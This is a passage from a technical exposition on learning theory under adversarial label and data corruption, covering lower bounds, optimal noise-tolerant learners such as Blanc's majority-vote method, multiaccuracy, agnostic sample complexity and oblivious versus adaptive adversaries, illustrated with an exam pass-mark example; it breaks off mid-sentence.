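The coin-toss attack flips each label independently with probability η, so it fits within the binomial budget. Under a hard cap, such as the one on label noise in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025), the adversary has to aim for fewer flips than the cap allows, because the number of flips is random.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples and η = 0.1, so the adversary can flip at most 100 labels. The two targets differ only on candidates with one particular score, who make up 16% of all candidates. The adversary tosses a fair coin for each example with that score and plans to flip its label on heads, so each of the 1,000 examples has a 0.08 probability of a planned flip. The number of planned flips has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 8.6. The cap is about 2.3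 standard deviations above the mean, so the plan exceeds it in about 1% of samples. In those samples, the adversary abandons the attack and leaves every label unchanged.

If the adversary never had to abandon the attack, the learner's error, averaged over samples and over the two targets, would be at least 0.08. The adversary gives up in about 1% of samples. Even if the learner makes no mistakes in those samples, its error there falls by at most 0.16, the weight of the disputed score, which lowers the average by at most about 0.0016. The average error is therefore at least 0.08 − 0.0016 = 0.0784, so for at least one of the two targets the learner's error, averaged over samples, is at least that large.

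At this sample size, a score that holds more of the candidates would not give a stronger bound. At 18%, the adversary's plan exceeds the cap in about one sample in eight, and the same calculation gives a bound of only about 0.068. Larger samples let the adversary leave a smaller margin below the cap. With 100,000 examples and a score that holds 19.4% of the candidates, the plan exceeds the cap in fewer than one sample in a thousand, and the bound rises to about 0.097. The bound approaches 0.1 as the sample grows.

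The adversary could also make only the first ηn planned flips. Blanc and colleagues use this approach to show that a learner that can handle a hard cap can also handle the binomial budget, provided it trains on a small random subsample of a large sample. The adversary skips at most about √n flips on average, so the subsample is unlikely to include an example whose flip was skipped.

### Why a good noisy error does not certify the truth

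In the coin-toss version of the exam, with true marks of 6 and 8 as the two possibilities, the main candidates compare as follows.

| Hypothesis | Clean error if the mark is 6 | Clean error if the mark is 8 | Noisy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark 6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Pass mark 7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pass mark 8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Coin toss at scores 6 and 7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pass mark 9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

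OPT is 0.1, so the first four hypotheses all meet the agnostic standard even with ε = 0. Yet either pass mark 6 or pass mark 8 is wrong about a fifth of the candidates.

The noisy error and the clean error differ by at most η. If η = 0.1, a pass mark of 9 with noisy error 0.2 must therefore be wrong about at least a tenth of the candidates, whatever the truth is. A hypothesis that meets the agnostic guarantee has noisy error at most OPT + ε, and OPT ≤ η, so its clean error is at most 2η + ε. This matches the lower bound for deterministic hypotheses up to ε. Randomised hypotheses can get close to η, as *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) proves for a learner that also has a reference sample.

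### When the adversary can replace inputs

Under malicious noise, the examples the adversary may corrupt are chosen at random, but it can still concentrate its corruption on one score by rewriting inputs. Kearns and Li proved that this is enough to make two targets indistinguishable again. If the class contains two rules of the kind described above, no learner can guarantee a clean error below ε when the malicious noise rate is ε/(1+ε) or higher.

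Their learner could ask separately for passes and for fails, so their proof uses four inputs. Diochnos gives a version with a single source of examples and two inputs, which fits the exam. Let a share 1−ε of the candidates score 9 and the rest score 7, and let the possible pass marks be 7 and 8. Both rules pass a 9, and they disagree about a 7. Whenever the adversary gets to replace an example, it enters a candidate with score 7 and the result that the target would not give. The learner then sees three kinds of record, with these probabilities:

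- score 9 with a pass: (1−η)(1−ε)
- score 7 with the true result: (1−η)ε
- score 7 with the false result: η

The last two are equal when η = ε/(1+ε). Passes and fails at score 7 are then equally common whichever mark is true, and a deterministic hypothesis that chooses the wrong mark has error ε. If the noise rate is higher, the adversary behaves honestly on the opportunities it doesn't need.

For ε = 0.1 the threshold is one example in eleven, so the adversary writes about 100 of 1,100 records. Of the 1,000 honest records, 900 have score 9 and 100 have score 7. If the adversary gives all its records score 7, about half the results at that score are false. If it could change only labels, it could falsify only about one result in eleven there.

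Kearns and Li summarise the theorem as a rule of thumb that 90 percent accuracy requires less than about 10 percent error in the data. The threshold does not depend on the sample size, but a learner needs more data as the noise rate approaches it. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner at noise rate ε/(1+ε) − Δ needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d is the VC dimension. At ε = 0.1, shrinking Δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the first term from 1,000 to 100,000.

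Solving the threshold for the error gives η/(1−η), which is 0.111 at η = 0.1. An adversary that picks which labels to flip can force an error of 0.2 at the same noise rate, because flipping labels creates a tie with fewer changes than adding them. If there are 100 honest passes, flipping 50 of them to fails creates a tie. A malicious adversary can only add labels, so it needs 100 fails.

Kearns and Li remark that their results also hold for hypotheses that toss coins, but this theorem does not. A hypothesis that passes every 9 and tosses a coin for each 7 has error ε/2 under both targets, which is below ε. The two-target sum still applies and gives a lower bound of ½ · η/(1−η), half the deterministic one. At η = 0.1 this is about 0.056. Blanc credits the bound to Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, who published it in 1999.

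With more than two targets, the method gives much stricter bounds for a learner that sees only passes. Suppose such a learner must keep its error below ε on true passes and on true fails separately. Take t inputs and t targets, where each target fails a different one of these inputs and passes everything else. Most honest passes fall on one other input, and the rest are spread evenly over the t−1 of these inputs that the target passes, with probability ε/(t−1) each. If the adversary inserts the missing input at the same rate, the learner can't tell which of the t inputs should fail. Kearns and Li conclude that no learner whose failure probability is below 1/t tolerates a noise rate of ε/(t−1). For symmetric functions on strings of 10,000 bits and ε = 0.1, the limit is about one example in 100,000. A learner that sees both passes and fails can tolerate any rate below ε/4, here 2.5%, by searching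 for the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples.

### Targets that are far apart

The argument requires two targets that differ on at most 2η of the inputs. If every pair differs on more than that, only one rule can have noisy error at most η, and with enough data the learner can identify it exactly. Error-correcting codes work the same way. A code is a set of strings, called codewords, any two of which differ in many positions. A receiver can recover the transmitted codeword whenever the number of errors is less than half the smallest distance between two codewords. In learning, the codeword is the target's full list of labels, and the adversary plays the role of the noisy channel.

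Parity functions are a standard example of targets that are far apart. Each parity function is defined by a subset of the bits in a string and labels the string 1 if an odd number of those bits are ones. When all strings are equally likely, any two different parities disagree on exactly half of them, because they disagree when an odd number of the bits that belong to only one of the two subsets are ones. The target is therefore recoverable for every η below 1/4.

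Suppose the target is a parity on strings of 100 bits, and an adversary sees the whole sample and flips at most 20% of the labels. The target disagrees with at most 20% of the labels, while a wrong parity that differs from the target on more than 40% of the sampled strings disagrees with more than 20%, so ERM will not choose it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given wrong parity differs from the target on 40% or fewer of m random strings with probability at most e^(−0.02m). Summed over all 2¹⁰⁰ parities, this bound falls below 1% at about 3,700 examples. The data then determine the target exactly with probability above 99%, even if a fifth of the labels are false, but no known polynomial-time algorithm finds it.

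At η = 1/4 the adversary can again toss a coin wherever two parities disagree, which leaves them tied. But the number of candidates stays small. Define the correlation of a parity with the labels as one minus twice its noisy error. For any labelling, the squares of these correlations over all the parities add up to at most 1. At most 1/(1−2η)² parities can therefore have noisy error η or less, which is six at η = 0.3. Coding theorists call the search for such a list "list decoding". *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics* (2022) describes the same situation for low-degree polynomials. If a function agrees with an unknown polynomial on only a small fraction α of the inputs, on the order of 1/α polynomials may be equally close to it, and only additional information can identify the right one.

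Blanc and colleagues also use codes to compare the two adversaries that may change inputs. The contradictory records that a malicious adversary leaves act as erasures, and a nasty adversary's replacements act as flips. Codes can correct about twice as many erasures as flips, which matches the factor of about two between η/(1−η) and 2η.

Parities are far apart only because the inputs are uniform. If the distribution puts all its weight on two strings, and two parities disagree on just one of them, the distance between the parities is the weight of that string, which can be as small as the adversary needs.

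### Trusted labels break the tie

A few labels known to be correct let the learner tell the two targets apart, which no number of corrupted labels can do. In the exam, these could be papers that a second examiner has re-marked. If the targets differ on a region of probability 2η, one trusted label from that region is enough, so a learner that can choose which paper is re-marked needs only one. If the papers are chosen at random, the chance that k of them all miss the region is (1−2η)^k. Bringing this chance below 1% takes 21 papers for η = 0.1 and 228 for η = 0.01. In general, a failure probability of δ requires about ln(1/δ)/(2η) papers.

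A few trusted labels are enough here because there are only two candidates. Suppose instead that the disputed region consists of 1,000 equally likely inputs with total probability 0.2, and that the class can label them in every possible way. The adversary again replaces all their labels with coin tosses. Each trusted label now reveals the correct label of only one input, and the learner still has to guess on every input without one. Reducing the unavoidable average error from 0.1 to 0.05 takes about 3,500 random trusted labels, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 11,500. The corrupted data contain no information about how to label these inputs, so the learner needs as many trusted labels for them as it would without any corrupted data.

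Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied how much a small trusted sample helps when most of the data may be false. In their semi-verified model, an α fraction of a large data set is honest, the rest is arbitrary, and the learner also has k verified examples. They apply a version of the two-target argument to estimating an average. If half of the data are real and the other half are a copy shifted by a large amount, no method can tell which average is real. A learner can still report both, and in their list-decodable model it succeeds if at least one answer on a short list is accurate.

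The two models are closely related. On the order of log m verified examples should be enough to choose from a list of m candidates. For example, nine random verified examples identify the true parity from a list of six with probability above 99%, because each label has an even chance of contradicting any given wrong parity. Conversely, a learner that needs k verified examples can do without them if it may return a list. It draws many groups of k examples from the untrusted data, treats each group as verified, and lists all the resulting answers. With α = 0.1 and k = 2, both examples in a random pair are clean about once in 100 draws, so 459 pairs include at least one clean pair with probability 99%.

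Charikar and colleagues proved guarantees for a broad family of estimation problems, including estimating the average of a distribution whose spread is at most σ. Their error is of order σ when more than half of the data are honest. When only a minority fraction α is honest, their method returns a list of answers, one of which has an error of order σ/√α, up to logarithmic factors. These results allow the adversary to rewrite examples completely, but they require the honest data to be well behaved, so that false data that pull the answer far off also look different from the honest data.

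*A Data Prism* (2017) applies the model to people who supply labels. Each of many workers reports the values of some yes-or-no variables. Only an α fraction are reliable, and the others may coordinate to mislead the learner. The number of verified values that the learner needs depends on α and on the desired accuracy and confidence, but not on the number of variables. This differs from the example with 1,000 disputed inputs because the adversary there could falsify half of the labels in any region it chose. Here it controls particular workers, and the reliable ones remain reliable on variables that nobody has verified. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) extends the idea to PAC learning, where the workers label inputs that the learner supplies. Only the labels can be false, but most of the workers may be wrong, and an earlier algorithm for learning from crowds fails immediately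 in that case.

A learner that chooses from a list can do no better than the best answer on it. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier methods could produce only lists of low accuracy, and a semi-verified learner that chose from such a list inherited the error. How best to combine many untrusted examples with a few trusted ones was still an open problem when the paper appeared.

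## Learners that reach the limit

No learner can guarantee a clean error below η, or below 2η if its hypothesis must be deterministic and the inputs may include a heavy point. ERM comes within any small ε of the deterministic limit, 2η. A practical method for the randomised limit, η, appeared only in 2026.

### Why ERM stays within 2η

Suppose an adversary sees the whole sample and flips at most an η share of the labels. The target then disagrees with at most that share. ERM's hypothesis h disagrees with no more labels than the target does, because the target was among the rules that ERM compared. Wherever h and the target differ, one of them disagrees with the label, so on the sample

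share where h ≠ c∗ ≤ share where h ≠ y + share where c∗ ≠ y ≤ 2η

By the triangle inequality, the distance from h to the target is at most the distance from h to the corrupted labels plus the distance from the corrupted labels to the target.

The adversary did not change the inputs, so they are still a fair sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, a rule with clean error above 2η + ε has probability at most e^(−2mε²) of differing from the target on no more than a 2η fraction of m examples. Ten of the eleven pass marks are wrong, so by a union bound over those ten, 1,382 examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. For an infinite class with VC dimension d, the number is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

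The same counting works when the adversary can also change inputs. Under nasty noise, h disagrees with at most an η share of the corrupted sample, and that sample differs from the clean one in at most an η share, so h is wrong on at most a 2η share of the clean sample. Under malicious noise, the target disagrees only with the adversary's examples, so h disagrees with at most ηn of the n examples. Even if all of those disagreements are on clean examples, h is wrong on at most ηn of the (1−η)n clean examples, a rate of η/(1−η).

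### One hypothesis close to every possible target

ERM finds the rule nearest to the labels, but the learner wants to be near the target. Blanc therefore asks for a single hypothesis h that satisfies a condition for every rule c in the class at once:

error of h against c ≤ share of labels with which c disagrees

The learner picks a hypothesis h that disagrees with each rule in the class on no larger a share of the sample than the labels do. The target is one of these rules and disagrees with at most an η share of the labels, so h is wrong on at most an η share of the sample. The learner doesn't need to know the target or η. A rule that fits the labels badly constrains h only weakly, because the adversary would have had to flip many labels if that rule were the target. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) can choose a rule that breaks this condition. Suppose the rules are pass marks on an exam,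 the true mark is 6, and the adversary flips the labels of the candidates who scored 7, a 0.1 share of the sample. Marks 6 and 8 then each disagree with 0.1 of the labels, so ERM can choose 8, which is wrong on 0.2 of the candidates.

One can show that a suitable h always exists by considering a game in which the learner picks h and an opponent picks a rule c. The opponent's score is the error of h against c minus c's disagreement with the labels. The learner wants a random mixture of hypotheses that keeps the expected score at or below zero whatever the opponent picks. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that such a mixture exists if the learner can keep the expected score at or below zero against every mixture of rules the opponent announces in advance.

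A majority vote is a good reply because, at every input, it disagrees with no more of the mixture than the label does. Suppose that, at some input, rules with 70% of the mixture's weight answer "pass" and the rest answer "fail". The vote is "pass", which disagrees with 30% of the mixture. The label disagrees with 30% if it is "pass" and 70% if it is "fail". Averaged over the sample, the vote's error against the rules is therefore at most the rules' disagreement with the labels, so the opponent's average score is at most zero.

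The vote may lie outside the class. Servedio calls a learner proper if it only outputs hypotheses from the class it is learning, and Blanc proves that no proper learner can reach the randomised limit, even by mixing rules from the class at random. For example, suppose the class has ten rules, each passing exactly one of ten equally likely candidates, and every label in the data is a fail. At η = 0.1, any of the ten rules could be the target. Any mixture of them gives at least one rule a weight of at most 0.1. If that rule is the target, the mixture picks a different one at least 90% of the time and is then wrong about two of the ten candidates, so its error is at least 0.18. A vote among all ten rules fails everybody, since each candidate gets one vote for a pass and nine for a fail. Its error is 0.1 whichever rule is the target.

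A vote over a large mixture can be so complex that good performance on the sample guarantees little on new inputs. Blanc therefore takes a majority vote of only k rules, drawn at random from the mixture, with k of order 1/ε². If 60% of the weight is for a pass, a vote of 101 drawn rules gives a fail in only about 2% of draws. Closer splits are reversed more often, but then nearly equal shares of the mixture disagree with each answer, so the mistake matters little. Votes of k rules form a class with VC dimension of order d·k·log k, which is roughly d/ε². Reaching accuracy ε takes about 1/ε² times that many examples, for a total of order d/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors.

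### Finding the hypothesis

The minimax theorem proves that h exists but does not give a way to find it. Blanc's search relies on an ERM oracle, a subroutine that returns the best-fitting rule in the class for any labelled data set. For some classes such a subroutine is very slow.

The search keeps a mixture of rules, starting with a single arbitrary rule. In each round, h is the vote of k rules drawn from the current mixture, and the search finds the rule c whose condition h violates most. This is the rule that best fits the labels when each example is weighted by the probability that h gets its label wrong. One call to the oracle, on data resampled with those weights, finds it approximately. If the violation is within the tolerance, the search stops. Otherwise, in round t, it adds c to the mixture with weight 2/(t+2) and scales down the existing weights so that the total stays 1.

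The number of rounds is of order 1/ε². Blanc proves this by showing that the search is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for minimising convex functions. He credits ChatGPT-5 with suggesting the connection.

In the two-target example, suppose a fifth of all candidates score 6, the only possible pass marks are 6 and 7, and the adversary has replaced the results at score 6 with coin tosses, half of which came out as passes. Each rule then disagrees with a tenth of the labels. Nine drawn rules vote, and the search stops when neither error exceeds 0.1 by more than 0.01. The search starts with all the weight on mark 7.

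| Round | Weight on mark 6 | Probability that h passes a 6 | Error if the mark is 7 | Error if the mark is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.86 | 0.171 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.14 | 0.029 | 0.171 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 0.73 | 0.147 | 0.053 |
| 24 | 13/25 | 0.55 | 0.110 | 0.090 |

As the tolerance shrinks, the mixture overshoots less in both directions and h approaches a fair coin. If 70% of the results at score 6 had been passes, mark 6 would disagree with 6% of all labels and mark 7 with 14%, and the only way to meet both conditions would be to pass these candidates with probability 0.7.

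### The best errors under each kind of noise

Blanc also proves optimal errors for malicious and nasty noise. The table leaves out the extra ε in each error, as well as constants and logarithms in the sample sizes and oracle calls.

| Noise | Best deterministic error | Best randomised error | The two errors at η = 0.1 | Examples | ERM calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1−η) | ½·η/(1−η) | 0.111 and 0.056 | d/ε² | 1/ε |
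| Nasty, input distribution unknown | 2η | 3η/2 | 0.2 and 0.15 | d/ε² | 1/ε |
| Nasty, input distribution known | 2η | η | 0.2 and 0.1 | d/ε² | no efficient search known |
| Labels only (agnostic or nasty classification) | 2η | η | 0.2 and 0.1 | d/ε⁴ | 1/ε² |

A learner that accepts slightly more than the optimal error needs far less data. With label noise, it can reach an error of 1.01η + ε using about d/ε examples and 1/ε oracle calls.

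The malicious case has the longest history. In 1999, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error of half of η/(1−η). They could approach it only with a sample larger than the set of all possible inputs, which let their learner memorise labels. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, they reached an error of 6/7 of η/(1−η), or about 0.095 at η = 0.1, but their method required solving a hard combinatorial problem. They asked whether a learner with a reasonable sample could do better, which they thought was not an easy question, and Blanc's learner shows that it can.

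His condition for malicious noise again covers every rule c. If c were the target, all the examples that contradict it would be the adversary's. Among the remaining examples, h may be wrong on at most half as many as contradict c. Votes of seven rules, replaced by a single drawn rule in 3 cases out of 19, satisfy this condition. Because the number of voting rules does not grow as ε shrinks, the sample size is of order d/ε² instead of d/ε⁴.

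Under nasty noise, the same learner misclassifies surviving honest examples that make up about η/2 of the sample. It may also misclassify every honest example the adversary removed, which adds another η, for a total of about 3η/2. Blanc and colleagues had already shown that any learner with error τ under malicious noise yields one with error of about τ(1−η) + η under nasty noise. Setting τ = η/(2(1−η)) gives the same total.

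An adversary can force a loss of about 3η/2 if the learner does not know the input distribution. Suppose two inputs, A and B, each have probability η, many other inputs share the rest evenly, and the class can label all of them in every possible way. The adversary moves nearly all of A's examples to B and gives them the opposite of B's true label. The two labels are then about equally common at B, so the learner can only guess, which adds η/2 to its expected loss. The adversary leaves a few examples at A, all falsely labelled, so that A looks like the other inputs. The learner follows those labels and loses another η. Blanc's proof gives a lower bound of 3η/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/d, for η up to about one third.

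A learner that knows the input distribution would notice that A's examples are missing. For each rule and each region of inputs, Blanc's learner for this case takes the fraction of examples that contradict the rule or lie in the region, and subtracts the region's true probability. For example, if a region with probability 5% holds 12% of the sample and another 4% of the sample contradicts the rule elsewhere, the adversary must have changed about 11% of the examples if that rule is the target. The learner then picks an h whose error against each rule is at most the largest estimate for that rule over all regions. It can estimate the distribution from about d/ε⁴ trustworthy unlabelled inputs, which are often cheaper than labelled ones. Whether an ERM oracle can make this learner efficient is an open problem.

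ERM is optimal among deterministic hypotheses under all of these models, but no single randomised learner is optimal under all of them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 records have the disputed score of 6, with 200 passes and 100 fails, and the possible marks are again 6 and 7. If the adversary can only change labels, the argument from the 70% case applies and h must pass a 6 with probability exactly 2/3. If the noise is malicious and the true mark is 6, the adversary added the 100 fails, and h may be wrong on at most 50 of the 200 honest passes, so it must pass a 6 with probability at least 3/4. If the true mark is 7, the adversary added the 200 passes and only 100 honest candidates have that score, so h could pass all of them and still meet its bound. A learner must therefore favour the majority label more strongly when false records are additions, because if the majority is false, few honest candidates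 have that score. The data are the same under both adversaries, so a learner has to know which one it faces to be optimal. If it doesn't know, it can use the malicious-noise learner, whose error under label noise is at most 3η/2 + ε, which is still better than the deterministic 2η.

### Multiaccuracy

The condition for label noise has a twin in research on algorithmic fairness. Write a pass as +1 and a fail as −1, and let h̄(x) be the average of the answers that h gives at input x. A predictor is multiaccurate up to τ if, for every rule c in the class,

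average of c(x)·(y − h̄(x)) ≤ τ

Blanc points out that the left side is exactly twice the amount by which h's error against c exceeds c's disagreement with the labels. Therefore h exceeds the bound by at most ε for every c if and only if it is multiaccurate up to 2ε.

Fairness researchers wanted a predictor whose average forecast is right for each of many groups of people. For each group, they added to the class a function that is 1 on the group and 0 elsewhere, along with its negative. Multiaccuracy then limits the error in the group's average forecast to τ divided by the group's share of the population. If the group contains one candidate in five and τ = 0.02, the average can be off by up to 0.1 on the scale from −1 to +1, or five percentage points in the pass rate. Existing algorithms for multiaccuracy thus also learn with label noise, although Blanc's own method can need less data.

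A multiaccurate predictor can still predict the noisy labels poorly. Its noisy error is at most its error against the best rule plus that rule's own noisy error, or 2·OPT in total, which beats guessing only if OPT is below one quarter. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) proves that at OPT = ¼, no way of processing a multiaccurate predictor's output is certain to beat guessing even slightly. Full agnostic learning, with noisy error close to OPT, is possible if the predictor is also calibrated, meaning that among inputs to which it gives a 70% chance of a pass, about 70% are labeled a pass. Blanc shows that such a predictor also converts into an optimal learner for malicious noise and for nasty noise with an unknown distribution, but this takes more data than his direct method.

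### How much data ordinary agnostic learning needs

Ordinary agnostic learning counts only noisy error. The classical result is that ERM's noisy error exceeds OPT by an amount of order √((d + ln(1/δ))/n) for n examples, and that no learner can do better when OPT is a fixed constant such as 0.2. With honest labels, where OPT is 0, the best learners have a much smaller error, of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n. The exact amount of data required for values of OPT in between was an open question until 2026.

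Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, proved that every proper learner, including ERM, can have an excess error larger than necessary by a factor of order √ln(1/OPT). Ignoring constants, that factor is about 2.1 at OPT = 0.01, so a proper learner can need about 4.6 times as many examples.

They also gave the first learner that does better than ERM. It looks for two nearly optimal rules that disagree on many inputs. Exactly one of the two is wrong on each of those inputs, so a large share of their errors falls there, and their error rate where they agree is below OPT. The learner repeats this on the inputs where the rules agree until that region is easy enough for ERM, and trains a separate rule for the inputs where they disagree. For very small OPT it still fell short of the optimum by a power of a logarithm.

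Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, removed that gap. With probability at least 1−δ, their learner's noisy error is at most

OPT + constant × ( √(OPT·(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n )

This bound matches a known lower bound up to a constant at every value of OPT, and the learner does not need to know OPT. The constant is 700 million, so the theorem gives the right rate of growth but not a usable sample size.

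Stronger assumptions on the labels change the rate. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each input always has the same label, although no rule in the class need fit all the labels. A learner that has seen an input then knows its label. If any two rules in the class disagree on at most K inputs, a combination of ERM and memorisation needs about K^(1/3)·d^(2/3)/ε examples, up to logarithms. For d = 1, K = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 10,000 examples, against a million for the classical bound. Memorising is safe only because error is measured against the noisy labels, so if an adversary chose the labels, the learner would memorise the false ones too.

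### Removing the coin

The learner of Mathiasen and colleagues produces an averaged prediction between −1 and +1, then applies a threshold to get a fixed answer. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026), which studies rules that may be undefined on some inputs, gives the identity behind this step. If a hypothesis answers at random according to such a prediction, its noisy error equals the average noisy error, over all thresholds, of the deterministic rules that answer +1 above a threshold. Some threshold therefore does at least as well as the randomised hypothesis, and the learner can find a good one by testing on held-out examples.

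The identity holds for any labels, so it also holds for clean error, but the learner cannot use it there because it has no clean labels on which to compare the thresholds.

When no input has high probability, Blanc removes the coin in another way. The learner tosses once for each input and reuses the result whenever that input appears. The adversary's labelling does not depend on these tosses, and no single toss affects the error much, so the fixed hypothesis has about the same error as the randomised one has on average. If no input has probability above p, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the increase in error by √(p·ln(1/δ)/2), except with probability δ. For p = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.015. The learner need not store a toss for every possible input, because it can generate each toss from a short random seed when the input arrives.

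### Acting on a coin toss

Where heavy points do exist, an examiner who must treat equal scores alike cannot decide results by tossing a coin. Blanc argues that probabilities are more informative than fixed answers, as in weather prediction, but the comparison only partly fits. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain expects rain on about seven in ten such days. When h passes 70% of the candidates who scored 6, the true result is still the same for all of them. The 70% is the share of passes recorded for that score in a register that someone has tampered with, not the probability that the pass mark is 6.

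The coin also helps less when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose that wrongly failing a candidate has a loss of 3, wrongly passing one has a loss of 1, and the data at score 6 are evenly split. Passing everyone with that score has a loss of at most 1 per candidate. The best coin passes them with probability 3/4 and has an expected loss of 0.75 whichever mark is true, so it cuts the worst-case loss by a quarter instead of half.

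Heavy points, the scores that many candidates share, take the least work to check, since one re-marked paper settles the result for everyone with that score. An examiner who does not randomize predictions can still use h to choose which papers to re-mark, starting with the scores where its probability is close to one half. This will still miss some errors. If the adversary flips every result at a score that a tenth of the candidates share, the recorded results there all agree and are all wrong, and h may give the wrong answer with certainty.

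## Whether seeing the data first makes the adversary stronger

ERM stays within 2η of the target whether the adversary commits in advance (oblivious) or sees the sample first (adaptive), because the proof only counts false labels in the sample. Few learners have such a proof. Most analyses assume that the examples are independent draws from one fixed, possibly corrupted distribution, and an adaptive adversary can break this assumption by making the examples depend on one another. What would it take for a learner that withstands every oblivious adversary to withstand the adaptive ones too?

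Blanc and colleagues (2022) use a contrived procedure to show that seeing the data first can make an adversary much stronger. The procedure receives fair random bits and accepts if the number of ones is a multiple of 100. With 10,000 bits, the number of ones has a standard deviation of 50, so the procedure accepts about 1% of samples. An oblivious adversary with a budget of 0.5% can shift the average number of ones by 50, but the number varies about as widely as before, so the procedure still accepts about 1% of the time. An adaptive adversary with the same budget can flip up to 50 bits, which is always enough to reach a multiple of 100.

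The remedy is to ask for a million bits, of which the adversary may flip up to 5,000, and count the 1s in a random 10,000. Because the adversary does not know which bits the procedure will count, the acceptance rate goes back to about 1%.

### One framework for many adversaries

Blanc and Valiant assign a cost of 1/η to flipping a label and limit the average cost per example to 1. Their framework also covers other types of corruption. For deletions, the adversary may replace an example with a blank at cost 1/η. For additions, about an η fraction of the sample starts out blank, and the adversary may fill in these blanks at no cost but change nothing else.

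The theorem below depends on D, the number of outcomes the adversary is allowed to choose from for one example. D is 2 for label flips, because the adversary can only keep the label or flip it, and it is also 2 for deletions. Under nasty noise, D is the number of all possible labelled examples.

### What a committed adversary cannot imitate

Suppose the honest data are fair random bits and the budget is 1/2. The adaptive adversary counts the zeros and ones and flips whichever are fewer, tossing a coin to break a tie. The bits are then all 0 or all 1, with equal probability. A learner that draws two bits at random from this sample gets 00 half the time and 11 half the time.

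An oblivious adversary with this budget can produce independent bits that each equal 1 with probability p, for any p it chooses. Two such bits differ with probability 2p(1−p). This is zero only if p is 0 or 1, and then the pair is always 00 or always 11. For every p, the probability of some event differs by at least 0.41 between the oblivious and adaptive adversaries.

However, a random mixture of oblivious adversaries imitates the adaptive one exactly. The mixture commits to all zeros or all ones by a coin toss before the sample is drawn. A mixture is no more harmful than its most harmful member, so if this one makes a learner fail 30% of the time, at least one of the two commitments makes it fail at least that often.

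Label flips allow the same trick on a smaller scale. In the exam with ten equally likely scores and η = 0.1, an adaptive adversary can falsify the results at 6 or at 7, whichever score has fewer candidates in the sample. Seeing the sample also helps the adversary stay under a hard cap. The number of candidates at a score chosen in advance exceeds the cap in nearly half of all samples, but the smaller of the numbers at 6 and 7 exceeds it in less than a quarter.

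### Training on a random part of a larger sample

Blanc and Valiant proved that a mixture of oblivious adversaries can always stand in for the adaptive one if the learner discards most of its data at random. Take any learner that uses n examples. Let it request m examples instead, with

m = O(n⁴ (ln D)² / ε⁴)

Suppose the adversary corrupts a sample of more than n examples, and the learner runs on n of them drawn at random. For any yes-or-no property of the learner's output, such as a clean error above 0.15, the highest probability an adaptive adversary can give that property is within ε of the highest probability an oblivious adversary can give it against the original learner.

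For label flips, the bound does not depend on the number of possible inputs, so nasty classification noise and agnostic noise are equivalent up to a polynomial increase in data. Under nasty noise on strings of 10,000 bits, ln D is about 10,000 times as large as it is for label flips, and m is about 100 million times as large.

These sample sizes are impractical. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and label flips, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ examples even without its constant. ERM needs no such increase. The theorem is useful for learners whose only guarantee is against oblivious noise, because it shows that extending the guarantee to an adversary that sees the data first takes at most a polynomial increase in sample size.

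In 2022, Blanc and colleagues conjectured that subsampling works in general and proved it for two special cases. The first is adversaries that can only add examples. The second is statistical query algorithms, which need no subsampling at all. These algorithms never look at individual examples. They request only averages, such as the share of candidates who scored above 7 and passed, and receive answers accurate to within a fixed tolerance. The rule that accepts multiples of 100 is not a statistical query algorithm, because a single bit can change its answer.

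Their argument for additions shows why the general case was harder. For any fixed set of added examples, the probability over the draw of the honest sample that these additions do noticeably better than the best oblivious adversary falls exponentially with the sample size. Because the learner sees only n examples, the number of sets of additions it could distinguish does not grow with the full sample, so the total probability over all of them is still small. This counting fails for deletions because the effect of deleting, say, the 17th record depends on what that record contains.

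The same paper shows that subsampling is about as good as any other defence. If some learner, regardless of running time, can use m examples to match the original learner's performance against an adaptive adversary, then subsampling from a sample of order m² also matches it.

### Why subsampling works

One half of the proof uses the argument about skipped flips under a hard cap to show that an adaptive adversary can do anything an oblivious one can.

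For the other half, suppose an adaptive adversary has corrupted m examples. Revealing k of them, chosen at random, splits the adversary's behaviour into cases according to their values. In the fair-bits example, one revealed bit is enough, since all the others equal it. An oblivious adversary can imitate a case if the n examples the learner draws are nearly independent and the budget allows their distribution.

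Revealing more examples makes the rest more nearly independent. If the remaining examples still depended strongly on one another, each newly revealed one would carry a lot of information about the others. But the honest examples were independent, and the adversary had only D options for each, so there is a limited amount of such information and it runs out. The remaining distance from independence is at most about

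n · √(ln D / (2k))

Revealing too many examples causes a different problem. The revealed examples also carry information about the honest versions of the others, so within a case the honest data may no longer follow the original distribution, to which the budget applies. The k revealed examples carry at most k·ln D units of information about the other m−k, or k·ln D/(m−k) for each. By Pinsker's inequality, which converts information into a bound on how well anyone can distinguish two distributions, this distorts the n examples that the learner draws by at most about

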